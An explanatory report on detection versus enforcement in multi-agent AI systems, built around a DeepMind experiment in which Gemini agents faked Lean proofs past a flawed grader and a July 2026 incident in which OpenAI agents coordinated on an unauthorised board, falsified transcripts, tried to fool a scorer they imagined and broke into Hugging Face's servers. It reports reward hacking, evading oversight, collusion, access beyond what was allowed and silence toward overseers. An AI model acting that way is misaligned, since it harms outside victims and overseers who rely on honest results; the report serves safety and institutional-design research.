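# Detection without enforcement: why AI agents that notice misbehaviour often cannot stop it, and what powers could change that

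## Detection, reporting and enforcement

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that each choose their own actions and share an environment, a task or a resource. The agents may be copies of one model dividing up a research problem, or rival companies' programs bargaining in the same marketplace. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote that such systems were still relatively rare but already traded million-dollar assets. They expected many more, because agents that act without waiting for a human have a competitive advantage.

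Most of these systems have norms, which are rules of behaviour that members are supposed to follow. Agents sometimes break them, and other agents sometimes notice, as happened in a hundred-agent mathematics experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites. Detection means that an agent or monitor correctly notices a broken rule. A report is a message about a suspected violation to a peer, a platform or a human. Neither changes anything by itself. Enforcement is an action that stops the violation, undoes its effect or penalises the violator, and a system can be excellent at detection without having any enforcement.

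### From noticing to stopping

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where agents post content and a norm forbids copyrighted images. If agent A posts a photograph that it copied from a news agency, six steps lie between that post and a fair resolution, and the process can fail at any of them even if all the earlier steps succeeded.

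1. Notice: agent B has to look at the photograph and recognise it. If every agent is busy with its own posts, nobody does.
2. Verify: B recognises the photograph but cannot open the news agency's archive to compare the two, so it has only a suspicion.
3. Report: B confirms the match and writes it in its own working notes, which no one else reads.
4. Decide: B's report reaches the site's moderator, who files it as minor and moves on.
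5. Act: the moderator rules against A, but the moderator's account has no permission to delete posts.
6. Hear an appeal: the photograph comes down, A turns out to have held a licence, and no one has the job of listening to A.

The response to misbehaviour can fail after detection, as it did in July 2026 when agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security software combined the early signals into a recognisable attack pattern, but it rated the alert too low and did not call the on-call team. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes such failures using a distinction from criminology between a guardian being present and being capable of intervening.

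Formal models tend to skip the step between detection and enforcement. Alechina and colleagues assume that whoever finds a violation can supply evidence that others can check in negligible time, so disputes never arise. That is reasonable for a copied photograph, but much less so for a misleading summary or a proof with a subtle gap, which may take more effort to check than to produce.

### The power to act and the power to complain

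The rest of this report refers to four powers that an agent or group of agents might have: rejecting a submission before it takes effect, removing an entry already in place, voting a peer out, and suspending or banning a peer. Each power changes the state of the system, whereas a complaint only informs someone else, so its effect depends entirely on what the recipient does.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists milder measures, including forcing an agent to redo its output under stricter constraints, lowering its score, and "soft exclusion", in which the agent keeps running but loses access to high-value partners and markets.

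In some designs, an agent's complaint can trigger enforcement. Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for shared knowledge bases in which agents with a good enough record may formally dispute an entry, but only a separate orchestrator program can change the entry's status, once the required conditions hold. A disputing agent can therefore start a procedure with a binding result, but cannot remove the entry on its own. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, starts from a rule under which any reported agent leaves the game and earns nothing from then on. Reporting is itself enforcement under that rule, so an agent can harm others through malicious accusations.

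### Making a violation impossible, or penalising it

Research on multi-agent systems drew a related distinction well before language models. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) separates regimentation, which makes it impossible to violate a norm, from enforcement, which responds to violations after someone detects them. In ordinary use, "enforcement" also covers blocking violations. Train tickets are a standard example. A barrier that opens only for ticket holders regiments the norm. On an open platform, passengers can break the norm, and inspectors enforce it by fining those they catch. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds a guard who puts passengers off the train if they refuse to pay.

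Prevention avoids both harm and the need for punishment, but it has drawbacks. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points to the agents' loss of autonomy. *Governing Governance* adds that designers cannot always build a hard constraint, and that a hard constraint leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency.

Prevention also requires detection unless a program can test the rule mechanically, which is easy for a limit on file size but not for a ban on plagiarism. On the website Alechina and colleagues describe, a volunteer checks a post before it goes live, and the system discards it if the volunteer finds that it breaks the norm.

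### When a violation pays

The usual way to reason about penalties goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In its simplest form, for an agent that gives up nothing else by breaking the rule, a violation pays when

G > p × q × F

where G is the gain from the violation, p the chance that someone notices, q the chance that notice leads to a penalty, and F the size of the penalty.

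Becker used a single overall probability of conviction. Splitting it into p and q follows the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who in *Deterrence* describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, such as arrest and then conviction given arrest. He sees no reason why equal changes in each should deter equally. The split matters for AI agents because different parties usually control p and q. Better monitoring raises p, but only someone with the power to act can raise q.

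Suppose a violator gains G = 10, the fine is F = 50, and the probability of detection is p = 0.9. If the agents who notice can do nothing and nobody else responds, the probability q that a detected violation is penalised is 0, so the expected penalty is 0 and the violator keeps its 10. Perfect detection would not change this, and neither would a fine of 5,000. If 30 percent of detected violations lead to a penalty, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 50 = 13.5, and the violator loses 3.5 on average. The break-even value of q is 10/45, or about 0.22. With q at 0.3, detection could fall from 0.9 to about 0.67 before violations became profitable again. A modest power to act can therefore deter more violations than a large increase in surveillance.

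The evidence that detection deters people comes from settings where being caught has consequences. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* rates the chance of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than even draconian punishment. But an arrest can harm a person whatever the court later decides. Nagin mentions censure by friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing. He also describes a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people pay, and he concludes that certainty deters only if it leads to something distasteful. An AI agent may lose nothing when its peers notice its cheating but cannot respond.

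The condition only partly describes language models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation on environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt worded the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied in every trial. Another version added a fine of $2,400 and an "unlikely" audit. The expected fine was then less than the $2,400 saving, so the condition predicts violation. Compliance by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent, but five models still complied in every trial.

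Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, so they are rough. Still, a weak penalty seems to be potentially worse than none for some models, because it makes a forbidden action look like one that is allowed for a fee. Visible enforcement increased compliance. Under a neutral wording of the rule and a weak fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent when it was told that a peer company had paid a fine.

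### Deterrence, incapacitation and speed

Incapacitation removes an agent's ability to do harm, whereas deterrence influences its choices. Nagin uses "incapacitation" for the crimes that imprisonment averts by physically isolating offenders. The National Institute of Justice judges prison good at keeping offenders off the street but poor at discouraging future crime. Revoking an AI agent's credentials or blocking its account is the equivalent, and it works whether or not the threat of penalties affects the agent's choices.

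That independence matters a lot here because many agents keep no memory between interactions. Johnson points out that such an agent may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. He concludes that sanctions must be access controls that the system itself applies, though his simulation did not test them. Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a compatible view from the 2026 incidents. They argue that classical deterrence needs an offender who anticipates a sanction, and they find nothing in the record that corresponds to such an offender. They also cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible "bad thoughts" produced models that hid their intent and kept misbehaving, so raising F in the condition above lowered p.

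Incapacitation depends on stable identity, because in an open system a banned agent can come back under a new name. Alechina and colleagues limit this by requiring a token for each post and giving newcomers none, so a new identity cannot post at first. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes that each agent sign its messages with a persistent identity, so that others can grant or withdraw that identity's access.

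The deterrence condition also has no term for time. A penalty of 50 next week counts the same as a penalty of 50 today, provided the violator expects it. But delay increases the harm to the victim. If the copied photograph does the website 2 units of harm an hour, removal after one hour limits the total to 2, while removal after a week leaves it at 336. A late fine may discourage the next violation, but it doesn't undo the harm from this one. Quarantine can limit that harm by placing a reversible hold on an agent or its output while someone checks the claim. However, *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* warns that some deception may be identifiable only after the fact, which would be too late for a hold.

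### Who bears the cost of enforcing

Checking other agents' work takes effort, and acting against them may invite retaliation. Everyone gains from enforcement but each would rather that someone else paid for it. This is the second-order free-rider problem. (The first-order problem is the one the norm exists to solve, such as taking from a common pool without contributing.)

In the website model of Alechina and colleagues, checking a post takes a little effort and brings the checker no direct benefit. In one equilibrium, nobody volunteers to check, and no agent would do better by being the only one to check. Alechina and colleagues propose a bounty to fix this. Posting costs one token, and an agent that finds a bad post receives 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that are bad. If 5 percent are bad, finding one earns 20 tokens, so each check earns one token on average.

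Paying bounties to agents that catch violations achieves perfect enforcement when violations are accidental, but cannot when they are deliberate. If the system caught every deliberate violation, agents would stop violating and checkers would never earn a bounty. They would then stop checking, which would make violations worthwhile again. The best a designer can do is choose a small tolerable rate of violations and keep the system near it. The model also assumes that the system discards any bad post a checker finds. Bounties only reward detection, so they would not help agents whose findings nobody acts on.

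### Errors in both directions

A false negative in enforcement is a violation that goes unpunished, and a false positive is a penalty on an agent that kept the norm. The rarer violations are, the larger the share of penalties that are false positives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions break a rule, and a checker flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 violations and 49 innocent submissions, so almost three in four flags are wrong. A system that acted on every flag would punish mostly innocent agents, which is why verification comes before the report and an appeal comes after the action.

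False positives are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If an honest agent faces a chance r of a wrongful penalty, honesty no longer fully protects it, and a violation is worthwhile when G > (p × q − r) × F. With the earlier numbers and r = 0.1, the right-hand side drops from 13.5 to 8.5, below the gain of 10, so cheating becomes worthwhile again even though the system catches and punishes as many cheats as before.

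Tolerating error also leaves room for dishonesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines a simulated marketplace that ignores a merchant's complaint rate until it rises somewhat above the background rate of false complaints. A perfectly calculating merchant can lie while keeping its complaint rate below that threshold. The resulting harm is small (0.023 on the study's scale) when the complaint channel is good, but rises to 0.125 when false complaints are four times as common.

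### Why designers withhold these powers

One reason to limit agents' enforcement powers is the risk of error, and there is some evidence that language models would use such powers badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and some models punished the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, before there was any history to react to.

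Agents can also abuse enforcement powers. An agent that can remove entries or expel peers can use that power against competitors, and a group of agents can vote to expel a lone critic.

Designers also want consequential decisions to stay with people. Hammond and colleagues list keeping humans in the loop as a research direction for multi-agent systems. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which set out how the companies' models should behave, both steer models towards raising concerns or declining to take part, and away from drastic action on their own. That choice is defensible, but it makes q the chance that a person reads the report, believes it and has the authority to act. If the agents post thousands of messages an hour and a person checks the queue once a day, that chance may be close to zero for most of what they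 report.

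## The DeepMind experiment: objectors without powers

In an experiment that Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2026, AI agents reported cheating to a channel that nobody was reading. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics. They did not set out to test whether the agents would cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Within an hour, one agent had found a way to cheat, and others copied it. Although about a quarter of the group objected, the cheating agents took every remaining problem.

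### The set-up

Paglieri and colleagues ran 100 copies of an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model. The copies had the same weights and core prompt, according to the technology site tbreak, but each had a randomised persona with its own mathematical field. The researchers presented the agents to one another as peers at a scientific conference.

The agents' task was to prove 71 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, a collection of problems written in Lean 4. Lean 4 is a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The problems included easy exercises, classical theorems and open research questions, such as whether Fermat numbers are square-free.

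In *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark lists three ways the agents could coordinate: a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Whenever an automated grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library, where every agent could read it. The system also permanently locked the problem to the agent that had submitted first, so no other agent could earn credit for it.

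The prompt forbade cheating, required genuine proofs, and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get around verification and reject the submission "with zero credit". Only the grader enforced this, and it did not fully check whether a submission proved the intended statement.

Agents could also send bug reports and grievances to the conference organisers through a private feedback tool. Nobody monitored the tool during the run. The researchers analysed the messages only afterwards, according to passages from the paper that skybrian posted to a web forum under the title *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*.

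This system therefore included only one of the four powers described in the previous section, the power to reject a submission before it takes effect. Only the grader had that power, not any of the agents.

### The run

The run began at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 of the 71 problems. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck on a harder one, found that it could make the grader accept a fake proof, and recorded the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

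The method spread through the library, where the system published every fake the grader accepted alongside the genuine proofs. Agents browsing there for good technique figured out how the fakes worked and saved the method in their own reference files, and some passed it on by direct message. Within 27 minutes the system had recorded all 34 remaining problems as solved.

The group took about 92 seconds per problem while it worked honestly, then about 48 seconds per problem on a set that included unsolved research questions. Someone watching only the count of solved problems would have had good reason to stop the run.

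Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Because there were 100 agents, each percentage is also a head count.

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Dismissed the rule, used the exploit and shared it |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used the exploit |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned peers, complained, boycotted or proposed repairs |
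| Unaware solvers | 62% | Never learned that the exploit existed |

The unaware solvers lost the most. They kept working on hard proofs while other agents emptied the pool. When they came back to submit a proof or ask for a new problem, they found nothing left. Some then checked for new tasks in an endless loop, and others left because they assumed the simulation was over.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 opposed it and 14 used it. The objectors were a majority of the informed agents but less than a quarter of the whole group, which would matter for any vote.

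### What the objectors did and what they lacked

Paglieri and colleagues blame missing tools for the objectors' failure. In a passage that Clark quotes, they say that no one monitored the feedback channel and that agents could not dispute a claim, remove a fraudulent entry or sanction an offender. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, adds that agents also could not reopen a problem.

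The agent prover-beta began its audit after it lost a difficult problem to another agent. A peer had asked it about some proofs in the library that made no sense. Prover-beta read them, realised that they were fake, and wrote back that "we have been swindled". But the fakes stayed in the library, where other agents could still learn from them. To act on its finding, prover-beta would have needed the power to remove entries, or at least to mark them as disputed.

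Prover-beta warned three peers, naming prover-theta and two other agents as culprits. Even if all three peers believed the warning, none could suspend the agents it named. Prover-beta also used the feedback tool to file formal reports demanding disqualifications. Only the organisers could disqualify anyone, and they were not reading the reports.

Prover-beta then stopped work and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until someone restored the integrity of the system. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the work, but no one was watching this run closely enough to notice that prover-beta's proofs had stopped. By withdrawing, it also left more of the pool to the cheats. For a boycott to work, the agents would have needed a collective power to close the pool until someone had dealt with the complaint.

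Prover-rho collected the best evidence. It built a test file in its own environment, confirmed that a fake proof would pass, and declined to submit one. It then posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board, filed a bug report, recorded the vulnerability in its memory and quit. Any agent could read the board, but 62 of them never learned about the exploit, presumably because they were busy with long proofs. Prover-rho also complained in the post that all the problems were already gone, so it probably posted at the very end of the 27 minutes or later. The power to hold new submissions would have helped it earlier in the run, but by then only a power to reverse past results could have helped.

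Agents that had not noticed the trick can also learn it from a public warning that describes it, so an objector that can only publicise a flaw may make things worse.

Prover-phi recognised that the proofs were absurd and demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems. Several other agents, including prover-omicron, proposed technical repairs to the grader, but they could not change the grader or pause it while someone considered the proposals. Prover-zeta and prover-iota also proposed repairs, although both had used the exploit.

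The agents completed the first three of the six steps in the earlier photograph example: they noticed, verified and reported. The process stopped at the fourth step because nobody was there to decide. Faster or more accurate detection by the same agents would not have changed the outcome. Even a person who checked the feedback tool every half hour could have missed the whole episode.

The evidence was also unusually good, because Prover-rho's test came close to the near-instant check that Alechina and colleagues assume. Fakes were common too, making up 34 of the 71 accepted proofs (48 percent) by the end. The error-prone checker from the previous section would have flagged about 31 of these fakes and two genuine proofs, so about 94 percent of its flags would have been correct, compared with roughly a quarter in the earlier example. Accusers in most systems will have less favourable odds,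 and their mistakes will matter more.

Enforcement powers would have gone to the cheats as well as the objectors. If every agent could remove entries, the 14 cheats could have removed genuine proofs, or tried to get prover-beta suspended before it sent its warnings. An agent's behaviour at a single moment would not have reliably shown whether to trust it, since the five converts all looked honest at first.

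Removing the fakes from the library would also have worked only briefly, until agents copied the method into their own files. After that, the useful powers were suspending the agents that used the method and fixing the grader.

### Why five agents changed sides

The converts' notes suggest that they changed sides for two reasons: the threat in the prompt stopped being credible, and honest work stopped paying.

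Prover-mu initially feared losing credit. It then saw in the library that other agents were successfully submitting fakes, and wrote that the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". In terms of the deterrence condition, prover-mu had learned that q was zero, since peers were detecting the cheating but no penalty followed.

Because the library was public, every reader could see from each accepted fake that the organisers were not enforcing the rule. The first unpunished violation therefore did more damage than the loss of one problem. If prover-theta's first fake had been visibly reversed, prover-mu would have had evidence that the threat was real.

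The second reason was the lock on solved problems. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" but gave up after they repeatedly took problems it was working on. Another agent saw the pool of problems shrinking and wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

An honest agent's chance of finishing a proof before a cheat took the problem fell quickly, and each agent that switched to cheating lowered it further. Suppose the cheats took the 34 problems in random order and at an even pace over 27 minutes. An honest agent that started a ten-minute proof at the beginning would have had a 17/27 chance, about 63 percent, of finishing while the problem was still open. If it started the same proof on a still-open problem 15 minutes later, with 12 minutes left, its chance would have been 2/12, or about 17 percent.

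In Becker's terms, the lock pushed the value of the honest alternative towards zero. A penalty that would have deterred cheating at 12:15 might therefore have been too small at 12:35.

These pressures explain only part of the cheating. Nine of the 14 cheats were exploiters, which ignored the rule without first trying to compete honestly. The 24 whistleblowers ran on the same weights as the converts and also knew that fakes were passing, but they refused to cheat. The agents' notes are also weak evidence of their motives, because the reason a language model gives for an action may not be what caused it.

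### Repairing the checker or building institutions

On the simplest reading of the experiment, the grader was broken and someone should fix it. Everything that followed depended on the grader accepting the first fake. If it had rejected that submission, the threat in the prompt would have been true, the library would have stayed free of fakes, and no agent would have lost a problem to a cheat. Formal mathematics is one of the few fields where a computer can do most of this checking, so regimentation, in the sense of the previous section, was a realistic option.

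Paglieri and colleagues reject this reading. According to tbreak, they call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They argue that repairing graders is an endless race in which the exploiters are faster and more persistent. They would instead give agents ways to resolve conflicts, a say in making the rules, and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or more serious violations. These proposals come from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

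The race argument is strong against a designer who bans one trick at a time, but weaker against the repairs the agents proposed. According to Kumari, they suggested checking in an isolated environment that the final theorem matched the original problem. This check would block a whole class of tricks at once. For this task, a better grader would probably have prevented more harm than any tribunal of agents.

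But even a very good grader covers only the rule it tests. If someone mistranslated a conjecture into Lean, an agent could prove the faulty version and earn credit for a problem that remained unsolved. A grader also cannot stop an agent from posting misleading advice on the bulletin board. For most work that companies give agents, such as research summaries or negotiations, no program can check the result as thoroughly as Lean checks a proof.

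Repairs also take time and authority. If agents find a new flaw halfway through a run, someone has to read the report, pause the grader, fix it, cancel the false results and reopen the problems. In this experiment nobody could do any of that within 27 minutes. An organisation that relies on repairing its grader therefore still needs a working procedure for complaints, so the two readings are less opposed than Paglieri and colleagues suggest.

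Two simpler changes would have helped, even without a system of sanctions. The organisers could have had a person or a program read the feedback tool, and they could have dropped the rule that the first accepted submission locks a problem. Without that rule, cheats would still have earned false credit, but they could not have locked honest agents out of a problem. This would have removed much of the pressure on the converts.

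The claim that the agents did not lack "normative capacity" also needs qualification. It fits the 24 objectors, which nobody had asked to police anything, but it fits the other informed agents less well, since 14 of the 38 that knew about the exploit used it. The claim is right that better average behaviour would not be enough in a group this large. If each of 100 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of starting to cheat, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In this run, one agent's discovery of the exploit was enough to start the cascade.

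Paglieri and colleagues also warn designers against responding by cutting off communication. The Indian Express quotes them as arguing that agents without a legitimate channel will set up hidden ones, and that designers should offer monitored channels that agents want to use. They contrast their experiment with cases such as the Hugging Face attack, where agents coordinated through improvised channels with little dissent.

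The Next Web goes further, concluding that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. It is right about the audit, because prover-beta found the fakes by reading the library. Its claim about the cheating is a guess, because most of the agents that used the exploit got it through the library, and no reported version of the experiment ran without one. Prover-theta might have taken every problem in the pool by itself, or it might have taken only a handful before the others solved the rest honestly.

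### How much one case can support

The experiment used one model on one kind of task, and models differ widely in how readily they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives October 2026 figures from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that range from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok. Muse Spark 1.3 was at 39 percent, and Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75 percent. A group built on another model, or on a mix of models, could split very differently.

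Both tbreak and The Next Web report that the split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred across independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. However, the reported timeline comes from a single run, and neither outlet says how much the shares varied in the others. Running 100 agents does not solve this, because they shared the same weights, read the same library and received one another's messages. Their choices were therefore not independent, and each run is closer to one observation of group behaviour than to a hundred.

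The experiment also does not show what the ban on cheating achieved. The ban failed to protect the problem pool, but it may be one reason 24 agents refused to cheat, so The Next Web may be wrong to conclude that it failed entirely. The warning also made Prover-mu hesitate until it decided the warning was empty. Measuring the ban's effect would require a comparison group whose prompt did not mention cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency to cheat.

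Some agents may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested. Prover-phi wrote that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web says that it guessed correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that nobody set out to test for cheating. Whether or not the guess was right, an agent that believes it is being tested may object more readily than it would in ordinary use, so the share of objectors in a commercial system could be lower than 24 percent.

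Paglieri and colleagues did not run a version in which agents had enforcement powers, and this is the most important gap. According to the Indian Express, the paper suggests that groups of agents may behave more predictably when they govern themselves, but the experiment did not test this proposal. Kumari more carefully notes that the study does not show that agents can reliably govern themselves in the real world.

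A direct test would keep the same model, problems and faulty grader, but let agents in some runs dispute entries or suspend peers. It would need to count both the fakes that agents caught and the genuine proofs they wrongly removed. It would also need to measure speed, since a procedure that took half an hour would have finished after the last problem was gone. Agents might misuse these powers. In the public-goods game described earlier, some language models punished the most conspicuous contributors, and the DeepMind run does not show whether prover-beta and the other objectors would have used such a power better.

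## The Hugging Face incident: witnesses who did not report

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents from OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the company had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Any agent that found the board could read what the others were planning, but none is known to have told a human.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

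### How the board led to the attack

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. According to OpenAI, most of its agents should work in isolation during training and evaluation. But one agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in an internal system that other agents also used, and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

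The agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have submitted the data and received full marks at once. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to fool the imagined scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, and it labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer.

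In the DeepMind run, prover-mu cheated after it decided that the threat of detection was a bluff. The OpenAI agents took the threat seriously and tried to defeat the detector. Agents had falsified the record of actions in at least 96 transcripts, mostly in small tests. A report from a peer is more valuable when agents can alter their own records, because the offender does not control the report.

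### Nine days from break-in to containment

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time since the board opened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent sets up the main board | 0 |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 35 hours |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets Hugging Face's servers to release data | 54 hours |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on those servers | 65 hours |
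| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment | 3 days |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | 4 to 5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | About a week |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | More than 11 days |

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the times up to 13 July but do not know why so many agents stopped on the 12th. The last two dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

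A report on the first night would have given OpenAI about 54 hours before the first break-in. That was long enough for someone who checked an inbox once a day to see the report, whereas the cheating in the DeepMind experiment lasted only 27 minutes. Without a report, nine days passed between the break-in and containment, and agents were still using the board on 19 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in the internal system where they left their messages. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the system on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and the new agents had built new boards by the following evening.

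Some people at OpenAI may also have witnessed the agents' collaboration, which began in May, without reporting it, although the Center for AI Safety describes it as "unnoticed by humans". According to commentary on OpenAI's technical report, there were several occasions, one in late May, when a team at the company saw agents using a message board, let them continue and did not tell senior staff.

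### How many agents objected

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack joined it, so most of the other 500 had probably stopped running by then or arrived later. The 500 should therefore not all be counted as abstainers.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged another agent's activity to be malicious and refused to take any part in it. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against both on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

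Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none did. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* quotes George Ingebretsen, who put the number at five or six. Even six would be only half a percent of the agents on the board. In the DeepMind run, 63 percent of the agents that knew about the exploit opposed it.

The count of three to six is uncertain. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It could easily have missed an agent that briefly considered reporting.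 The count of zero actual reports is probably more reliable, because a report would have been harder to miss.

One objection did change another agent's behaviour. An agent with access to stolen email credentials wanted to write to the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped it. The objector was apparently 38148c, the agent that had found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

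No technical control enforced that veto. It worked because the agents had developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared tools, and because the first agent asked before acting. These conventions often failed. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead. Still, the agents had improvised something close to the power to reject an action before it takes effect, which DeepMind's objectors lacked, and they used it mostly to keep their cheating organised.

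### Why they stayed silent

GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis gave three reasons why the few agents that considered reporting did not do so. Some thought it was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person, and one of them wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some instead raised their concern on the board, where the readers included the agents responsible. One agent called for urgent containment there after it saw a private key in a log.

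The lack of a reporting channel is a weak explanation for why the agents as a group did not report. They got onto the open internet and into another company's servers, yet none is known to have looked for a way to contact a person. The explanation is stronger for the few agents that were scrupulous. Agents had opened many of the routes to the outside by breaking rules, so an agent that would not use a stolen account may have had no legitimate way to write to anyone.

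These reasons also apply to no more than six agents. For nearly 1,200 others, the search found no sign that they had considered reporting, and if they never did, the lack of an address to report to was not what stopped them.

A shared goal explains more of the agents' failure to report. Every agent stuck on an impossible task stood to gain from a general way of fooling the scorer, and lost nothing if another agent succeeded. DeepMind's cheating agents harmed members of their own group, whereas the victim in July was outside the agents' group.

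The agents' loyalty went beyond self-interest, and some ended their own runs or risked failing their tasks to collect information that could only help others. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI also blames persistence. In its technical report, quoted by Reece (2026), the company says that the agents rarely "gave up", even when a task appeared impossible. Such persistence gives an agent good reason to protect a scheme that might complete its task.

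Shared context probably contributed, but running on the same model cannot alone explain the silence, because DeepMind's agents also all ran on one model and still split into cheats and objectors. A more important difference may be whether agents could see anyone objecting. Paglieri says in Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* that after one agent publicly denounced the cheating, others joined the "resistance" as fast as the cheating had spread. An OpenAI agent that reached the board on 11 July found hundreds of peers working on the attack and little sign of dissent.

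Some outside evidence suggests that instructions affect whether a model reports wrongdoing. Willison, in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*, recalls the finding that Anthropic's Claude 4 might report wrongdoing to the authorities if a user had told it to "take initiative". That finding concerned human misconduct, so it may not apply to misconduct by other agents. OpenAI's training may also have discouraged reporting. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took assignments from unfamiliar agents on the board. The investigators did not examine this explanation.

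### What an official channel might have changed

Some of DeepMind's agents complained through their feedback tool, while OpenAI's agents reported nothing. The tool may explain the difference, because an agent that sees one learns that it may complain and where.

The comparison cannot establish this, because the two groups also differed in model, training, task and incentives, and DeepMind's prompt had explicitly banned cheating. A proper test would give agents the same impossible tasks with and without a reporting tool, and with and without an instruction to use it. If the tool alone made little difference and the instruction made a large one, designers would know to focus on instructions.

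### The hotlines

Two hotlines for AI agents launched in September 2026, as Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported. Greenblatt built one, the AI Contact Hotline, for agents with limited internet access. The other, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full access and lets them choose whether to make a report public. Both also accept reports from people.

According to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*, agenthotline.ai also offers text that developers can copy into their agents' instructions. The text tells agents to immediately report any credible evidence they find of unauthorised access, a security breach or misuse of login details. Few agents thought of reporting in July, so this text may do more good than the hotline itself.

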